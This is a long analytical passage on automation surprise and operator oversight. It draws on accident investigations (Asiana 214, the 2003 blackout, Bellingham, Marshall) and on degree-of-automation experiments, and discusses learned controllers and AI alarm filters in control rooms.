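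The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the NTSB, this switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. The investigator Roger Cox explains that HOLD is meant to let a pilot adjust the thrust temporarily without disconnecting the autothrottle. The pilot then lowered the nose. He was now controlling the descent with the engines at idle, but neither he nor the automation was controlling the speed.

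The pilots apparently believed that the autothrottle was still controlling the airspeed. On the 777 it normally activates if the speed drops too far, but not in HOLD mode. At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to its intended approach speed of 137 knots and was still slowing. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until below 100 feet, which was too late.

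A small text label on the primary flight display, the screen that shows speed, altitude and the angle of the nose, showed the difference. It read HOLD, but would have read SPD if the autothrottle had been controlling the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, and the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides record that the pilot flying had not called out his selection of FLCH SPD. The crew could also have unintentionally made the autothrottle control the speed again by turning off both flight directors, but AIN reports that they never had both off at the same time.

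The airline argued that the pilots' belief was reasonable and that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed after a pilot put it in HOLD, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014). The NTSB held the crew mainly responsible, but it also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error", as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Mode confusion explains why the pilots did not expect the speed to fall, but it doesn't fully explain why they didn't notice when it did, because the airspeed was on the same screen and they could have read it without understanding HOLD.

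Researchers also disagree about how to explain such events. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes two approaches. One is to compare what an individual thought with what that person should have known, and the other is to examine how people and equipment together produced an understanding that made sense at the time. The first approach suggests teaching pilots about HOLD. The second also raises the question of why a pilot's thrust correction should turn off speed control at all.

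### Comparing two state diagrams

Engineers can look for mismatches between how a machine works and how its operator thinks it works before an accident happens. In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method that compares two state diagrams. The first shows the machine's states and the events that move it between them. The second shows what the operator believes those states and events to be. An analyst can draw the second from manuals, training courses or interviews.

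The analyst starts both diagrams in matching states, applies every possible event, and records each pair of states that results. If the machine is in state m and the operator believes it is in state u, an event e leads to a new pair:

(m, u) → (M(m, e), U(u, e))

Here M gives the machine's next state and U gives the state the operator expects. A mismatch occurs wherever the expected state does not correctly describe the machine's actual state. A machine with 20 states and an operator's diagram with five can produce at most 100 pairs of states, so a computer can check them all.

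Here is a much simplified version for the Asiana flight. The last column is a reconstruction, since nobody can be sure what the pilots thought at each moment.

| Event | What the autothrottle does | What the pilot expects it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approach begins | Controls speed | Control speed |
| Pilot selects FLCH SPD | Sets thrust for a climb | Control speed |
| Pilot pulls levers to idle | Leaves levers alone (HOLD) | Control speed |
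| Speed falls below target | Leaves levers alone (HOLD) | Add thrust |

The diagrams first differ at the second event, before the aircraft is in danger. An engineer who found this mismatch during design could remove a state, change the label or add an alert.

The comparison also finds actions that have two effects when the operator expects only one. Sarter and Woods describe an example from a 1990 crash at Bangalore. Selecting a lower altitude normally just gave the aircraft a new target, but if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, it also triggered a descent mode with the engines at idle. The pilot probably did not know the aircraft was that close, and the crew discovered the mode only ten seconds before impact.

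The method has worked on a real system. In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby used an automatic checking program to reproduce a known surprise in the MD-88 airliner, in which the aircraft flew through the altitude where its pilots expected it to level off. Rushby knew what he was looking for, so this is weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown problem. The method also depends on an accurate diagram of what operators believe, and two operators may believe different things. Even with an accurate diagram, it would miss errors by operators who know a rule but fail to use it. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, about 15% of the pilots could describe what the autothrottle did during take-off but did not apply this knowledge when asked how to abandon a take-off.

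### The state estimator that stayed off

Software in a grid control room can have a similar problem. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the official final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), MISO, which coordinated reliability among grid companies in the US Midwest, had no working state estimator during that afternoon. A state estimator is the program that fits a model of the network to its measurements.

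At about 12:15 the program stopped producing acceptable results because its model showed a line in Indiana as in service when it was out. To fix this, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes. He corrected the model, ran the program by hand, and by 13:07 had good results from both the state estimator and contingency analysis. He then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40.

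The program had two modes, automatic and manual, and the analyst believed he had returned it to normal. He could not have discovered the mistake from his last check, because a successful run gives the same result in either mode. The first sign of the mistake was the lack of a new result five minutes later. This resembles the missing indications in Sarter and Woods's simulator. A display of the latest result's age, with an alert after six minutes, would have given staff a sign that automatic runs had stopped.

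The forgotten trigger was only one reason MISO lacked the program. When staff switched the trigger back on, the program failed again, because a line in Ohio had tripped at 14:02 and the model still showed it as in service. They did not have a good contingency analysis until 15:41, about an hour after they started work on this second problem. With the trigger on, they would probably have seen the problem soon after 14:02. At the same pace, they would have solved it shortly after 15:00, around when the first of several important lines in northern Ohio failed. MISO would then have had about an hour before the blackout spread, while the local grid company, FirstEnergy, was without its alarms. It is impossible to know whether MISO's staff would have used that hour well.

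### Controllers without named modes

A learned controller may have no separate modes for an operator to confuse, because it can calculate every action from all of its inputs with a single set of weights. It might run a pipeline's pumps gently on most days and hard on a few, without any label changing on the screen. No engineer decided where one behaviour ends and the other begins, so there is no state diagram to compare with the operator's beliefs.

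*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode problems to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what the system will do. When a learned controller has no named modes, only the first difficulty disappears. The other two probably get worse, because the operator has no mode name, such as HOLD, to look up. Automation surprise is therefore a more useful concept than mode confusion for learned controllers, because it depends on what the operator expected and not on how the software works.

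A learned controller could also be easier to work with than a flight management system. If its actions change gradually with conditions, it avoids the abrupt switches that surprised pilots. An operator who has watched it for a year may predict it well on ordinary days, but that experience will help less with unfamiliar inputs, which may be near the limit of what the controller can handle.

Most learned controllers will also have ordinary modes, such as on, off and advice only. If a controller kept calculating and displaying its decisions after someone disconnected it from the equipment, an operator could make the same mistake as MISO's analyst. Swissgrid's proposal to combine two forecasting models could create a less obvious mode, and operators would need to see which model was dominant.

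The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its intent, function and output, not just its mode. To show its intent, a controller like the Autopilot could display the imbalance it forecasts for the next hour and the reserves it plans to order, which would help operators anticipate what it will do next. The reasons for that plan are harder to display because the forecast comes from a learned model.

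A company could measure surprise directly by replaying past situations to operators, stopping each one before the controller acted, and asking what the controller would do. Sarter and Woods used a similar test when they asked pilots which labels they expected to see during take-off, and only a quarter named both of the important ones. Repeating the test each time the controller is retrained could show whether operators' expectations are out of date.

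### A simulated grid with more and more AI

Operators may also have to respond to AI that another company runs. RAND attributed the decline in its grid simulations to operators without AI, who struggled to understand the moves of operators with AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), the working paper on the simulations, does not support this explanation.

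The "operators" in the paper are simulated companies, not people in control rooms. Some are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and the rest are aggregators, which choose how much their customers consume. Each has its own costs or revenue, and all of them pay a large penalty if total production and consumption don't match. Tapia and colleagues measured performance as total benefits minus the costs and the penalty.

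The companies usually take turns to revise their choices. A company picks option a with this probability:

P(a) = exp[T × u(a)] / Σ exp[T × u(a′)]

Here u(a) is the company's payoff from option a, and the sum covers every option the company can consider. A higher T makes the company more likely to choose the best option, but even a terrible option has some chance of being chosen. Companies with AI consider their whole range of options, while those without it consider only options close to their current choice.

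Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of AI use. With three AI companies of each kind, performance rose quickly and stayed fairly stable. With six, ten or twelve of each kind, it rose faster, but more runs later fell to a much worse level and stayed there. On the paper's scale, the best result is close to zero and the worse level is about −4.5 million.

The decline began when an AI company happened to choose a very bad option far from its current one. The next company to act often couldn't compensate, because it was the wrong kind, could not make a large enough change, or made a mistake of its own. Companies without AI could only make small mistakes, so they steadied the system. In this model, they had no expectations about the other companies, so the others could not confuse or surprise them.

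"AI" in these simulations mainly means a wider choice of actions. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. In their version of it, every company had the full range of options, and runs also fell to the bad level. They also gave AI companies faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best option, but none of these caused a similar decline. A real company would be unlikely to let software choose a terrible option at random when it could calculate the payoff beforehand. The model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and the paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

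For a grid company, the more useful result is that limiting how far a controller can move in one step prevented the worst outcome, though it reduced performance somewhat. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI companies to options near their current ones, the runs settled at about −970,000. This was far better than the bad level but worse than the average of roughly −15,000 in runs with only a few unrestricted AI companies. In a real control room, the limit could also give operators time to notice an unexpected action before the next one, but testing that would require human participants.

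## Missing and misread alarms in three infrastructure failures

Operators usually learn of an unexpected event from an alarm, but the alarm may fail to sound, or the operator may explain it away. Official investigations describe minute by minute how this happened in three accidents: a petrol pipeline fire at Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, the blackout that spread from FirstEnergy's grid in Ohio in 2003, and an oil spill at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. These control rooms used ordinary SCADA with alarm or leak-detection software, not AI, but a learned controller would probably depend on the same kind of system for its data.

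### Bellingham: the control system stops responding

On 10 June 1999, an operator at the Olympic Pipe Line Company was about to switch a petrol delivery from one customer's tanks to another's. The switch normally raised the pressure, which operators handled by starting a second pump at Woodinville, an unstaffed station further down the line. The timeline comes from NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002).

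| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3:00 | A system administrator adds two records to the SCADA database while SCADA is running the pipeline |
| 3:10 | The computer starts logging errors; the administrator finds no mistake in his records and leaves without telling the operators |
| 3:18 | The operator ends the first delivery and the pressure rises; his command to start the Woodinville pump fails |
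| 3:19–3:21 | The interval between readings grows from 3 seconds to about 30, then to more than 400 |
| 3:23 | An electrician at another station shuts down a pump after the operator telephones him |
| 3:25 | The Bayview terminal shuts down by itself and its inlet valve starts to close |
| 3:28 | The pressure at the closed valve reaches 1,494 pounds per square inch (psi), and the pipe bursts some 20 miles upstream |
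| 3:48 | SCADA returns to normal |
| About 4:00 | A supervisor approves a restart |
| 4:11–4:17 | The operator reopens the valve and restarts the pumps |
| 4:29 | The leak-detection software issues an alert; at about the same time, an employee on his way home phones to report a smell of petrol |
| 4:32–4:34 | The operator closes valves to isolate the rupture |
| 5:02 | The petrol catches fire |

About 237,000 gallons (900,000 litres) of petrol escaped into a creek that ran through a park. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died. Olympic estimated that a third of the petrol escaped because of the restart.

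An excavator had gouged the pipe during building work at a water treatment plant in 1993 or 1994. Later inspections detected defects in the area, but Olympic never dug up the pipe to examine it. The pressure at the rupture was about 1,433 psi, slightly below the limit Olympic had set for that section, so an undamaged pipe would probably have held. A relief valve at Bayview should have diverted petrol before the pressure got high enough to close the inlet valve, but it had the wrong parts for its pressure setting and did not open reliably.

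The NTSB concluded that the administrator's database work probably caused the computer fault, although nobody could reproduce it. All of Olympic's users shared one login, which could take computing capacity away from the program that ran the pipeline.

The operator's reasoning is partly unknown, because he declined to speak to investigators during a criminal inquiry. He seems to have understood the problem before the rupture. He tried to start the right pump, and when that failed he found someone who could slow the flow by hand. The NTSB thought that after the rupture he probably mistook the low pressure for a sign of a slack line, one not completely full of liquid. A pressure record showing the rupture became available at about 4:04, seven minutes before he reopened the valve. He would have had to build the display himself to see it, because Olympic had not finished its screens for the Bayview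 terminal, which had opened six months earlier.

Company practice also made a restart seem safe. High pressure had closed the Bayview valve 41 times since the terminal opened, and each time the operators had restarted the line without incident. Olympic did not investigate these closures as abnormal events because the valve was working as designed. The company's manual required a pressure test before a restart if a valve had closed unexpectedly and no leak was evident, but the supervisor apparently saw no need for further checks.

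### FirstEnergy: the alarms fail silently

Olympic's operators noticed within minutes that their computer had stopped responding. FirstEnergy's operators lost only their alarms at first, so they had less reason to suspect a fault. The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes the sequence at FirstEnergy and the trouble with MISO's state estimator that afternoon.

| Time (p.m.), 14 August 2003 | Event |
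|---|---|
| 1:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 2:32 | AEP, a neighbouring grid company, phones about a shared line that briefly tripped; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 2:41 | The computer that runs the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over with the stalled program |
| 2:54 | The backup fails |
| 3:05 | A major line sags into a tree and trips |
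| 3:08 | Technicians restart the main computer and believe they have fixed the problem, but the alarms remain stalled |
| 3:32 and 3:41 | Two more major lines trip |
| About 3:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |
| 4:06 | Another important line trips, and the blackout begins to spread |

Trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall were part of the physical cause. The first line to fail was carrying less than half of its rated load, so overloading did not cause that failure. Each failure then pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

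General Electric, which supplied the alarm software, later traced the stall to a programming error that let two processes change the same data at once. The program stopped processing alarms without warning the operators. The backup computer did not help because it inherited the stalled program. When both computers were down, the operators' screens took up to a minute to update instead of a few seconds.

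FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. When AEP called again about the shared line, a FirstEnergy operator still saw no problem, because no alarm had come in. This is automation bias in response to the absence of an automatic warning. The operators had other evidence, including calls from outside the control room, but they took almost an hour and a half after the stall to conclude that their own system was at fault.

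FirstEnergy's practices made this more likely. The technicians received automatic notice of the computer failures but did not tell the operators, and after the restart they did not ask whether alarms were arriving. The control room had no large map display that might have shown that lines were out of service. The company also did not routinely run contingency analysis.

Working alarms would have told the operators about the loss of the first major line an hour before the blackout spread. The task force concluded that they could have stopped the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06. It is less certain that they would have done so, because deliberately cutting power to a large part of a city is a hard decision for someone who has never practised it. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the US pipeline regulator, cites a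 finding that grid operators had trained on the job and were poorly prepared for the abnormal conditions of that day.

### Marshall: a rupture that looked like a gap in the oil

The alarms worked when Line 6B, a 30-inch crude oil pipeline across Michigan, ruptured at Marshall. The Canadian company Enbridge ran the pipeline from a control room in Edmonton, and NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes what happened there over three shifts.

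| Shift | Time, 25–26 July 2010 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5:58 p.m. | The pipe bursts in the last minute of a planned shutdown; three alarms appear almost at once |
| First | 6:03 p.m. | The leak-detection software has raised its most severe alarm |
| First | 6:05 p.m. | An analyst attributes the alarm to column separation; it clears within minutes because the flow has stopped |
| Second | 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls the emergency number about a strong smell; firefighters find no source |
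| Second | 4:04 a.m. | The operator restarts the line; leak alarms begin eight minutes later |
| Second | 5:03 a.m. | The operator stops the line |
| Second | 7:20–7:52 a.m. | The operator tries again, with the same result |
| Third | 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to look and accepts a third restart |
| Third | 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker reports oil in a creek; Enbridge begins closing valves a minute later |

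About 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres) of oil escaped. Enbridge pumped 81% of this into the broken pipe during the two restarts, so without them the spill would have been roughly 160,000 gallons. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012.

The physical cause was cracks that had grown in corroded steel where the pipe's protective tape had come loose. An inspection in 2005 found six crack-like defects in the section that later burst, but Enbridge did not repair them.

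Column separation is a gap in the oil. If the pressure in a line falls low enough, some of the liquid turns to vapour, usually where the pipe changes height or is not completely full. When the pumps restart, the new oil has to fill the gap before the pressure can rise further down the line. Until then, the operator sees the same readings a rupture would produce: low pressure and more oil going in than coming out.

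Column separation was a plausible explanation that night. The first alarms came during a shutdown, when pressures are erratic anyway. Oil had drained into tanks at the delivery points, which could have left part of the pipe empty. An inspection device was in the line, so staff had closed the valves at one pumping station and had to start up without its pumps. The analyst on the second shift also realised that nobody had adjusted the leak-detection software for the closed valves, which gave him a reason to doubt its alarms.

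There was also evidence against it. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, with the nearest notable rise 13 miles downstream. During the first restart, a shift lead estimated that about 20 minutes of pumping would close the gap. By 5 a.m. the operator was pumping 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. If he had pumped at that rate all along, more than 300,000 gallons were missing, over twice what the pumps could deliver in 20 minutes. That did not settle the matter, though, because a pipe of that size holds nearly 190,000 gallons a mile, so two miles of empty pipe on the 293-mile line could have held all the missing oil.

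Before the second restart, the analyst told a shift lead that the leak alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable when column separation was present. He may have been right about the software, but he was assuming that column separation was present, which was what they were trying to determine. Once they accepted that it was, further leak alarms could not count as evidence of a leak, so the diagnosis became very hard to disprove.

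Several people had doubts. During the first restart, the operator on the second shift remarked that either he was refilling a drained line or the line was leaking. An operator at the receiving terminal told both shift leads and the analyst that there might be a leak. On the third shift, another operator checked the records and found the pressure drop from the evening before. The regional manager was not convinced, partly because nobody had phoned the company and he thought someone would smell a rupture. People had been phoning the local emergency number all night, but dispatchers had told them that firefighters had already investigated. Like FirstEnergy's operators, the manager took the absence of a report as evidence that nothing was wrong.

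The NTSB put much of the blame on Enbridge, citing "pervasive organizational failures" that included inadequate training of control-room staff. The company's procedures required staff to exchange certain information at a shift change but did not require them to write it down. The operator who took over on the second shift said nobody had told him about the evening's alarms, and one of his shift leads did not hear about the leak alarm or the planned restart.

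### Why staff overrode the ten-minute rule

Enbridge required operators to shut a line down if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. The company adopted this rule after a 1991 spill at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in which one of its pipelines released about 1.7 million gallons of oil. A time limit helps when two causes produce the same readings, because an operator can stop the pumps without first proving there is a leak.

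At 4:24 a.m., after the pressure at Marshall had stayed near zero, the operator told a shift lead that the line had been running for ten minutes. The shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping. A colleague then pointed the other shift lead to a draft procedure she had used earlier in the year. Under the draft, an operator who knew of column separation would calculate how long the line needed to refill, and the ten minutes would begin only after that.

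The draft addressed a real problem, since a large gap can take more than ten minutes to fill. But it applied only to known column separation, and nobody had established that column separation was the cause. It also made the limit depend on that diagnosis, although the limit was meant to guard against the diagnosis being wrong. The draft required the calculation before the start-up, but the shift lead made it with the pumps already running.

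Two hours later, an on-call supervisor said the staff could either treat the alarms as a leak or treat them as column separation and try again. He favoured trying again. A restart would put a delayed delivery back on schedule if he was right, but if he was wrong, every minute of pumping would add thousands of gallons to the spill. The staff discussed at length which cause was more likely, but they seem to have given less weight to how much worse it would be to restart with a leak than to wait without one.

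### Alarms in other pipeline accidents

The NTSB had warned the industry about such errors five years earlier. *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines*, a study it adopted in November 2005, reviewed 13 accidents on hazardous liquid pipelines between 1992 and 2004. Investigators also surveyed control centres, visited 12 companies and interviewed 69 people. Some aspect of SCADA had made ten of the accidents worse. The main problem was a delay between an operator recognising a leak and the start of efforts to limit it.

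These 13 accidents are not a representative sample of leaks because the NTSB had investigated all of them. The study therefore can't show how often operators catch a leak before it becomes an accident worth investigating.

The 1996 accident at Gramercy, Louisiana, illustrates how timing affects whether an operator understands an alarm. According to the NTSB, an alarm indicating that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it appeared 11 seconds after one alarm and four seconds before another. The operator did not read it fully and misinterpreted it. When the same kind of alarm appeared on its own an hour later, he understood it and reacted. After the accident, the company reviewed its leak alarms and reduced them from 150 to 200 a day to 60.

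The survey suggested that many companies had done no such work. More than a quarter did not rank their alarms by importance, and 26 of 78 control centres had no plan for reviewing them. Operators also learn from false alarms to wait before acting. In an accident at Kingman, the operator saw an alarm for a rapid pressure change and waited for the pressure to return to normal, as it had in the past.

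Of 28 pipeline systems with leaks of more than 50,000 gallons, 16 had leak-detection software, and it was the first to detect six of the leaks. Faster detection does not guarantee a faster response. At Winchester, Kentucky, in 2000, the software detected the leak within a minute, but the operators took two hours to shut the line down. The NTSB also counted Bellingham as a quick detection, in 13 minutes. The NTSB appears to have counted from the restart, since the alert came an hour after the pipe burst.

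### How well the accidents fit Bainbridge's argument

The FirstEnergy failure is strong evidence for Bainbridge's point that someone has to notice when an alarm system fails. The operators depended on software to alert them to changes, and they had no routine way to detect that it had stopped. Skill decay explains much less of the failure. The operators had also been busy, spending part of the early afternoon asking power stations to support the voltage.

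Bellingham also supports the point about dependence, though less clearly. The operator could start a pump at an unstaffed station only through SCADA. Readings were more than 400 seconds apart, so he might have been looking at pressures from almost seven minutes earlier. The pressure at Bayview rose from 215 to 1,494 psi in about a minute. He had 16 years of experience, had recently received a strong performance rating and tried the standard response. A more skilled operator would still have lacked current readings and a working pump command. SCADA had recovered by the time of the decision to restart, which probably had more to do with 41 harmless valve closures and an unfinished display than with automation in general.

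Marshall is weaker evidence for the ironies of automation. The leak-detection software raised an alarm within five minutes, but people rejected the correct warning for most of a day, which is the opposite of automation bias. They misdiagnosed the problem, and the company's training, shift changes and tolerance for exceptions allowed the mistake to persist.

The Marshall failure is also hard to attribute to skill decay. The operator on duty when the pipe burst had 29 years of experience but was requalifying after six months of leave, which might have dulled his skills. But his equally experienced mentor also stopped worrying when the alarm cleared. The operator who restarted the line had about three and a half years of experience, and he suspected a leak earlier than most of his seniors. All of them routinely started and stopped pipelines themselves, so automation had not taken that practice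 away. They had little practice in recognising ruptures because ruptures are rare, and operators of a fully manual pipeline would have had the same problem.

Marshall does fit Bainbridge's wider point that routine work is poor preparation for rare emergencies. Operators who learn on the job see column separation far more often than a rupture, so they learn to expect it. More time controlling the pipeline by hand would mostly have given Enbridge's staff more experience with column separation, the harmless explanation. The remedy is practice with simulated ruptures, which the NTSB recommended in 2005.

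### What an AI alarm filter would have changed

An alarm filter selects and orders the alarms an operator sees, and may suggest a cause. A learned filter would do this based on past alarms and what followed them. This could help in a case like Gramercy, where the important message arrived between two others. In a feasibility study for the gas industry, INGAA (2016) examined whether patterns of SCADA alarms could reveal a rupture that a person reading alarms one at a time might miss.

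At FirstEnergy, an AI filter fed by the stalled alarm program would have had nothing to process. Its empty list might have reassured the operators more than one from ordinary software. A separate program that read the line measurements directly could have detected that a line had gone out of service without an alarm appearing. A simpler safeguard, which needs no AI, is to send a test alarm every few minutes and have a separate device sound if the test doesn't arrive.

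At Bellingham, an alarm filter would have helped little before the rupture, because too few alarms reached the operators and slow readings would have left it with old data. It would have been most useful after 4:04, when the record of the pressure spike and sudden drop became available. A program that checked this record before any restart might have prevented the loss of about 79,000 gallons. But if engineers had trained it on the 41 earlier closures of the Bayview valve, it could also have learned that a closure there is safe to ignore.

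The same problem would have been worse at Marshall, because the records of past alarms would have included the analysts' explanations. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 start-ups with leak alarms, and one of them was a rupture. A filter that labels every case as column separation is right 99.9% of the time but misses the rupture. If analysts had also labelled the rupture as column separation, the filter would appear to be right every time. A company would have to add simulated ruptures to the training data and test the filter on them separately.

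Hiding alarms is riskier than ranking them. The NTSB suggested in 2005 that SCADA could suppress repeated alarms and alarms whose cause the operator already knows, such as an alarm for increased flow after a start-up. This reduces clutter when the operator is right about the cause. At Marshall, the staff thought they knew the cause, so a filter based on their explanation could have hidden the repeated leak alarms that helped make the second-shift operator uneasy.

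A better tool for Marshall would have kept the evidence together across shifts. It could have shown the pressure collapse at 5:58 p.m., the severe leak alarm that followed within five minutes, and the amount of oil still missing after each restart. It could also have listed evidence that would distinguish a rupture from column separation, such as a crew's report from the site. The third-shift operator found the pressure drop by looking through old data, so software could probably have found it before the first restart. The staff might still have dismissed the result, as they dismissed the leak alarms.

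Enbridge could also have enforced its own rule by programming SCADA to stop the pumps after ten minutes without normal pressure. The two restarts lasted a total of about an hour and a half. If a timer had limited each to ten minutes and the pumps had run at a steady rate, roughly 500,000 fewer gallons would have escaped. Such a timer would follow Bainbridge's advice to shut down automatically where shutdown is simple and cheap. It would sometimes stop a healthy line that needed longer to refill, and engineers would have to ensure that the stop did not cause a pressure surge. It would also need a limit on restarts, because the supervisor who approved the second one could otherwise have kept approving more.

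## How much of the task to automate

A timer that stops a pump after ten minutes takes one narrow decision away from the operator. Most control-room work is harder to divide, and a company has to choose how much of it to automate. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine performs, from gathering information to acting. Software that warns of an overloaded line has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the software also recommends a breaker to open, and higher still if it opens the breaker by itself. Some systems can't be ranked this way. A program that diagnoses every fault but proposes no action does more of the analysis, but less of the deciding, than one that makes a rough diagnosis and suggests an action.

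### The out-of-the-loop problem

Situation awareness is knowing what the process is doing, what that means and what it will do next. The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed this three-part definition in the 1980s, measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions. She might ask a grid operator how heavily a line is loaded, whether it would overload if a neighbouring line failed, and whether the problem will be worse by six o'clock.

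Someone who has been watching a process instead of controlling it may intervene more slowly or less well. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, which Endsley and Esin Kiris linked to situation awareness in an experiment published in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some had no help, some received advice from an expert system, a program that reasons from written rules, and for others the program made the decisions. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone.

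People who had relied on more automation took longer to decide. They could still report the basic facts but had a weaker grasp of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that these people had stopped working through the information and were only watching. One laboratory session is too short for skills to decay, so an operator could have this problem on the first day with a new controller.

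### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Fourteen tested students, three tested experts such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and one tested Air Force staff new to the task.

Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, counting results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

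| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, somewhat lower workload, and worse performance when people had to do the task by hand again. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Nine experiments measured performance before and after a failure. In eight, automation had a more favorable effect on routine performance than on performance after the failure, and the ninth found no effect on either.

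The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double them, and only the result for routine work would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five of the separate experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

Onnasch and her colleagues' best-known conclusion is that the harm grows sharply once the machine moves from analysing information to selecting an action. Six experiments spanned this change, but only two measured performance after a failure. The average tau in those two was −0.90, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The idea is still plausible, since people generally remember an answer better if they produced it. It implies that an operator who chooses each switching action will know the grid better than one who approves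 a program's choice, even if both look at the same screen.

Tau describes how consistent an effect is, not how large. A company that has to decide needs the size. Suppose that more automation gains an amount g on every decision while it works and costs an extra amount L each time it fails. If it fails in a share p of decisions, it pays only when:

p < g / (g + L)

If automation gains €1,000 per decision and each failure loses an extra €1 million, it has to fail less than about once in 1,000 decisions to be worthwhile. The 18 experiments can't be used to estimate either amount for a control room. They also didn't support the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because the benefits and drawbacks both appeared to grow with each increase in automation.

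### Licensed nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from students doing simple tasks would hold for trained crews. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) describes their test with licensed operating crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power station. The crews carried out procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system, each doing more of the work than the last. In some trials a valve failed to close.

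The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides that seems to cover the same experiment, puts the awareness result right at the threshold of significance (p = 0.05). The operators did report more out-of-the-loop difficulty with the more automated versions, as predicted, and this result was statistically clearer.

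The slides also cover three other simulator studies. In one at the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and could ignore the system.

In a 2009 study at Halden in Norway, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study did not vary the degree of automation, so it can't show whether the crews would have done better with less automation.

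For the remaining study, from 1998, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into those with high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of how many automatic devices had acted and for how long. Almost any scenario could come out as high or low, depending on the formula they used. A grid control room would be just as hard to score, because relays, automatic generation control and several advisory tools all run at once. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether such scales are any use to people who design highly automated systems.

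Other studies of complex tasks also report less negative results than the student experiments. One of the 18 experiments tested working air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation had no effect on any of its six measures. In railway signalling, *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) found that workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption, and that performance varied least between people at the highest degree of automation. However, the disruption appears to have been in the train service, while the automation kept working.

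### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues based their 2020 reply to Jamieson and Skraaning, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, on the same distinction. They pointed out that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose the machine's help or receive wrong advice from it, whereas a procedure system that keeps working might well help a crew find a stuck valve.

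On a grid, the nuclear experiment corresponds to a power station shutting down while Swissgrid's Autopilot works normally. The lumberjack effect applies when the Autopilot itself fails, for example by ordering reserve against a shortage that does not exist. Operators have to handle both kinds of event, but the experiment is useful evidence mainly about the first.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were most important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing that the valve is open. That undermines the claim that awareness improved, at least awareness of the plant's current state, which is what someone taking over needs most.

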